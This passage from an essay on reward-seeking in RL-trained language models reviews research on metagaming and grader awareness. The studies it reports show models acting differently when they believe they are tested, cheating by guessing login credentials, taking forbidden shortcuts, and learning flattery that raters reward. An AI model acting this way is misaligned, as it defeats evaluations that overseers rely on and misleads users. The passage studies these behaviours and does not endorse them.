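*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies a related behavior called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people grade or oversee it when the task does not raise the subject. OpenAI says this reasoning increased during the reinforcement learning of o3 and newer models, in games and ability tests as well as safety tests. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the model increasingly followed hints about its reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning continued.

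In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a reader quotes the researchers' report that reasoning about reward also rose when they gave safety-trained models further ability training. This counts against the hope that instilling good values first will keep an interest in reward from developing. The evidence is thin, however. The researchers did not investigate the finding in depth, and both kinds of training came after the model had read about RL, whereas the rejoinder concerns an agent that has not yet learned of its training.

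Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports results from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In some coding tasks, Anthropic found signs that the model expected a grader, usually without writing anything about it. This was mostly a passive expectation, but sometimes the model seemed to choose its actions to satisfy the grader. Both became more common during training.

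When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with a grader, the model earned less reward. It also flagged minor decisions as judgement calls less often, and less often announced that it had followed the user's instructions. The substance of its solutions changed little. These results suggest that the model's idea of a grader affected some of its behaviour, mainly how it presented its work. The signals were weaker in real use inside the company than in training. Anthropic found no cause for concern about the model's alignment, though it made these measurements on a version that differed from the released one.

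Some cheating fits Turner's account better. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training. A habit that spreads from one task to similar ones would produce this result without any wish for reward. The same model successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model.

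Newer models appear more sensitive to whether they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from simulated conversations used to check for misbehaviour. A reviewing model judged that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a choice, in 43 percent of its conversations. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32 to 36 percent. cheema points out that these figures don't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

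In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. peralice chose the change in wording that seemed most revealing and called the work very tentative. The added sentence might also have worked as a reminder of what the developers wanted. Unlike Højmark and colleagues' documents, the experiment did not separate that effect from the effect of awareness of being tested.

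*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions the whole idea of metagaming, arguing that any capable language model will infer what kind of situation produced the text in front of it, so there is no clear line between a task's scenario and facts outside it. This is a fair objection to counting every mention of a grader as a warning sign, but a weaker one to experiments that change a model's beliefs about the grader and measure what it then does.

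### What would decide the dispute

Turner has since become less sceptical. By the time RL begins, a language model has read about reward and about AI systems that seek it, so it can have thoughts about reward from the start, and training can strengthen them. The 2022 essay did not take this into account. Turner still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce a reward optimizer by itself.

Turner has also said what would prove this wrong. After ordinary RL, the model would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70 percent of the time when it could have only one, across varied situations. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself. A stricter version uses a model that has never read about AI, so that it can't be imitating stories about misbehaving machines. The o3 results do not meet this standard, because the model was still trying to finish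 its task.

The opposite result would be a model that has had a lot of RL, knows exactly what its grader rewards, and still does what its developers intended when the grader rewards something else. In the honesty experiment, the early version of o3 came closer to this than the late one. To test the reply about order, a researcher could show two models the same examples of good behaviour, one model before it learned about its training and the other after, and compare what they did when the grader made mistakes.

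### Whether the hard problem would disappear

If Turner is right, many trained agents will have no desire to rewrite their reward computation, which removes much of the worry behind the easy problem. The hard problem does not depend on such a desire. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour because those replies earned high ratings. If an honest report earns a 6 and a flattering one a 9, reinforcement strengthens flattery, whether or not the assistant knows what a rating is.

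Turner's advice to keep the reward button away from an agent early in training is also harder to follow when the reward comes from human raters. A developer can lock up the code that computes a reward, but a model trained on human ratings has to show raters its work from the start. It can pick up habits that please them before it has formed values that would make it reject those habits. Skilful training would have to avoid rewarding these habits, which requires raters to recognize when a model is successfully manipulating them.

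Another reply under Demski's write-up makes a similar point about training examples. A developer might punish a model for interfering with its reward circuitry and reward it for leaving the circuitry alone. The model would learn nothing about manipulating people from those examples, and a developer who has not worked out what the training is meant to achieve may overlook this gap.

The objection does suggest a solution that the other remedies don't offer. An assistant that has come to value honest dealing would turn down the flattering report even if it knew the report would earn a 9. MONA's designers acknowledge that an agent could also acquire harmful motives that did not come from its reward. The content of the values therefore matters, and even benign ones may not be enough. An assistant that values its user's satisfaction and has no interest in reward could still decide that the easiest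 way to satisfy the user is to lower the user's standards.
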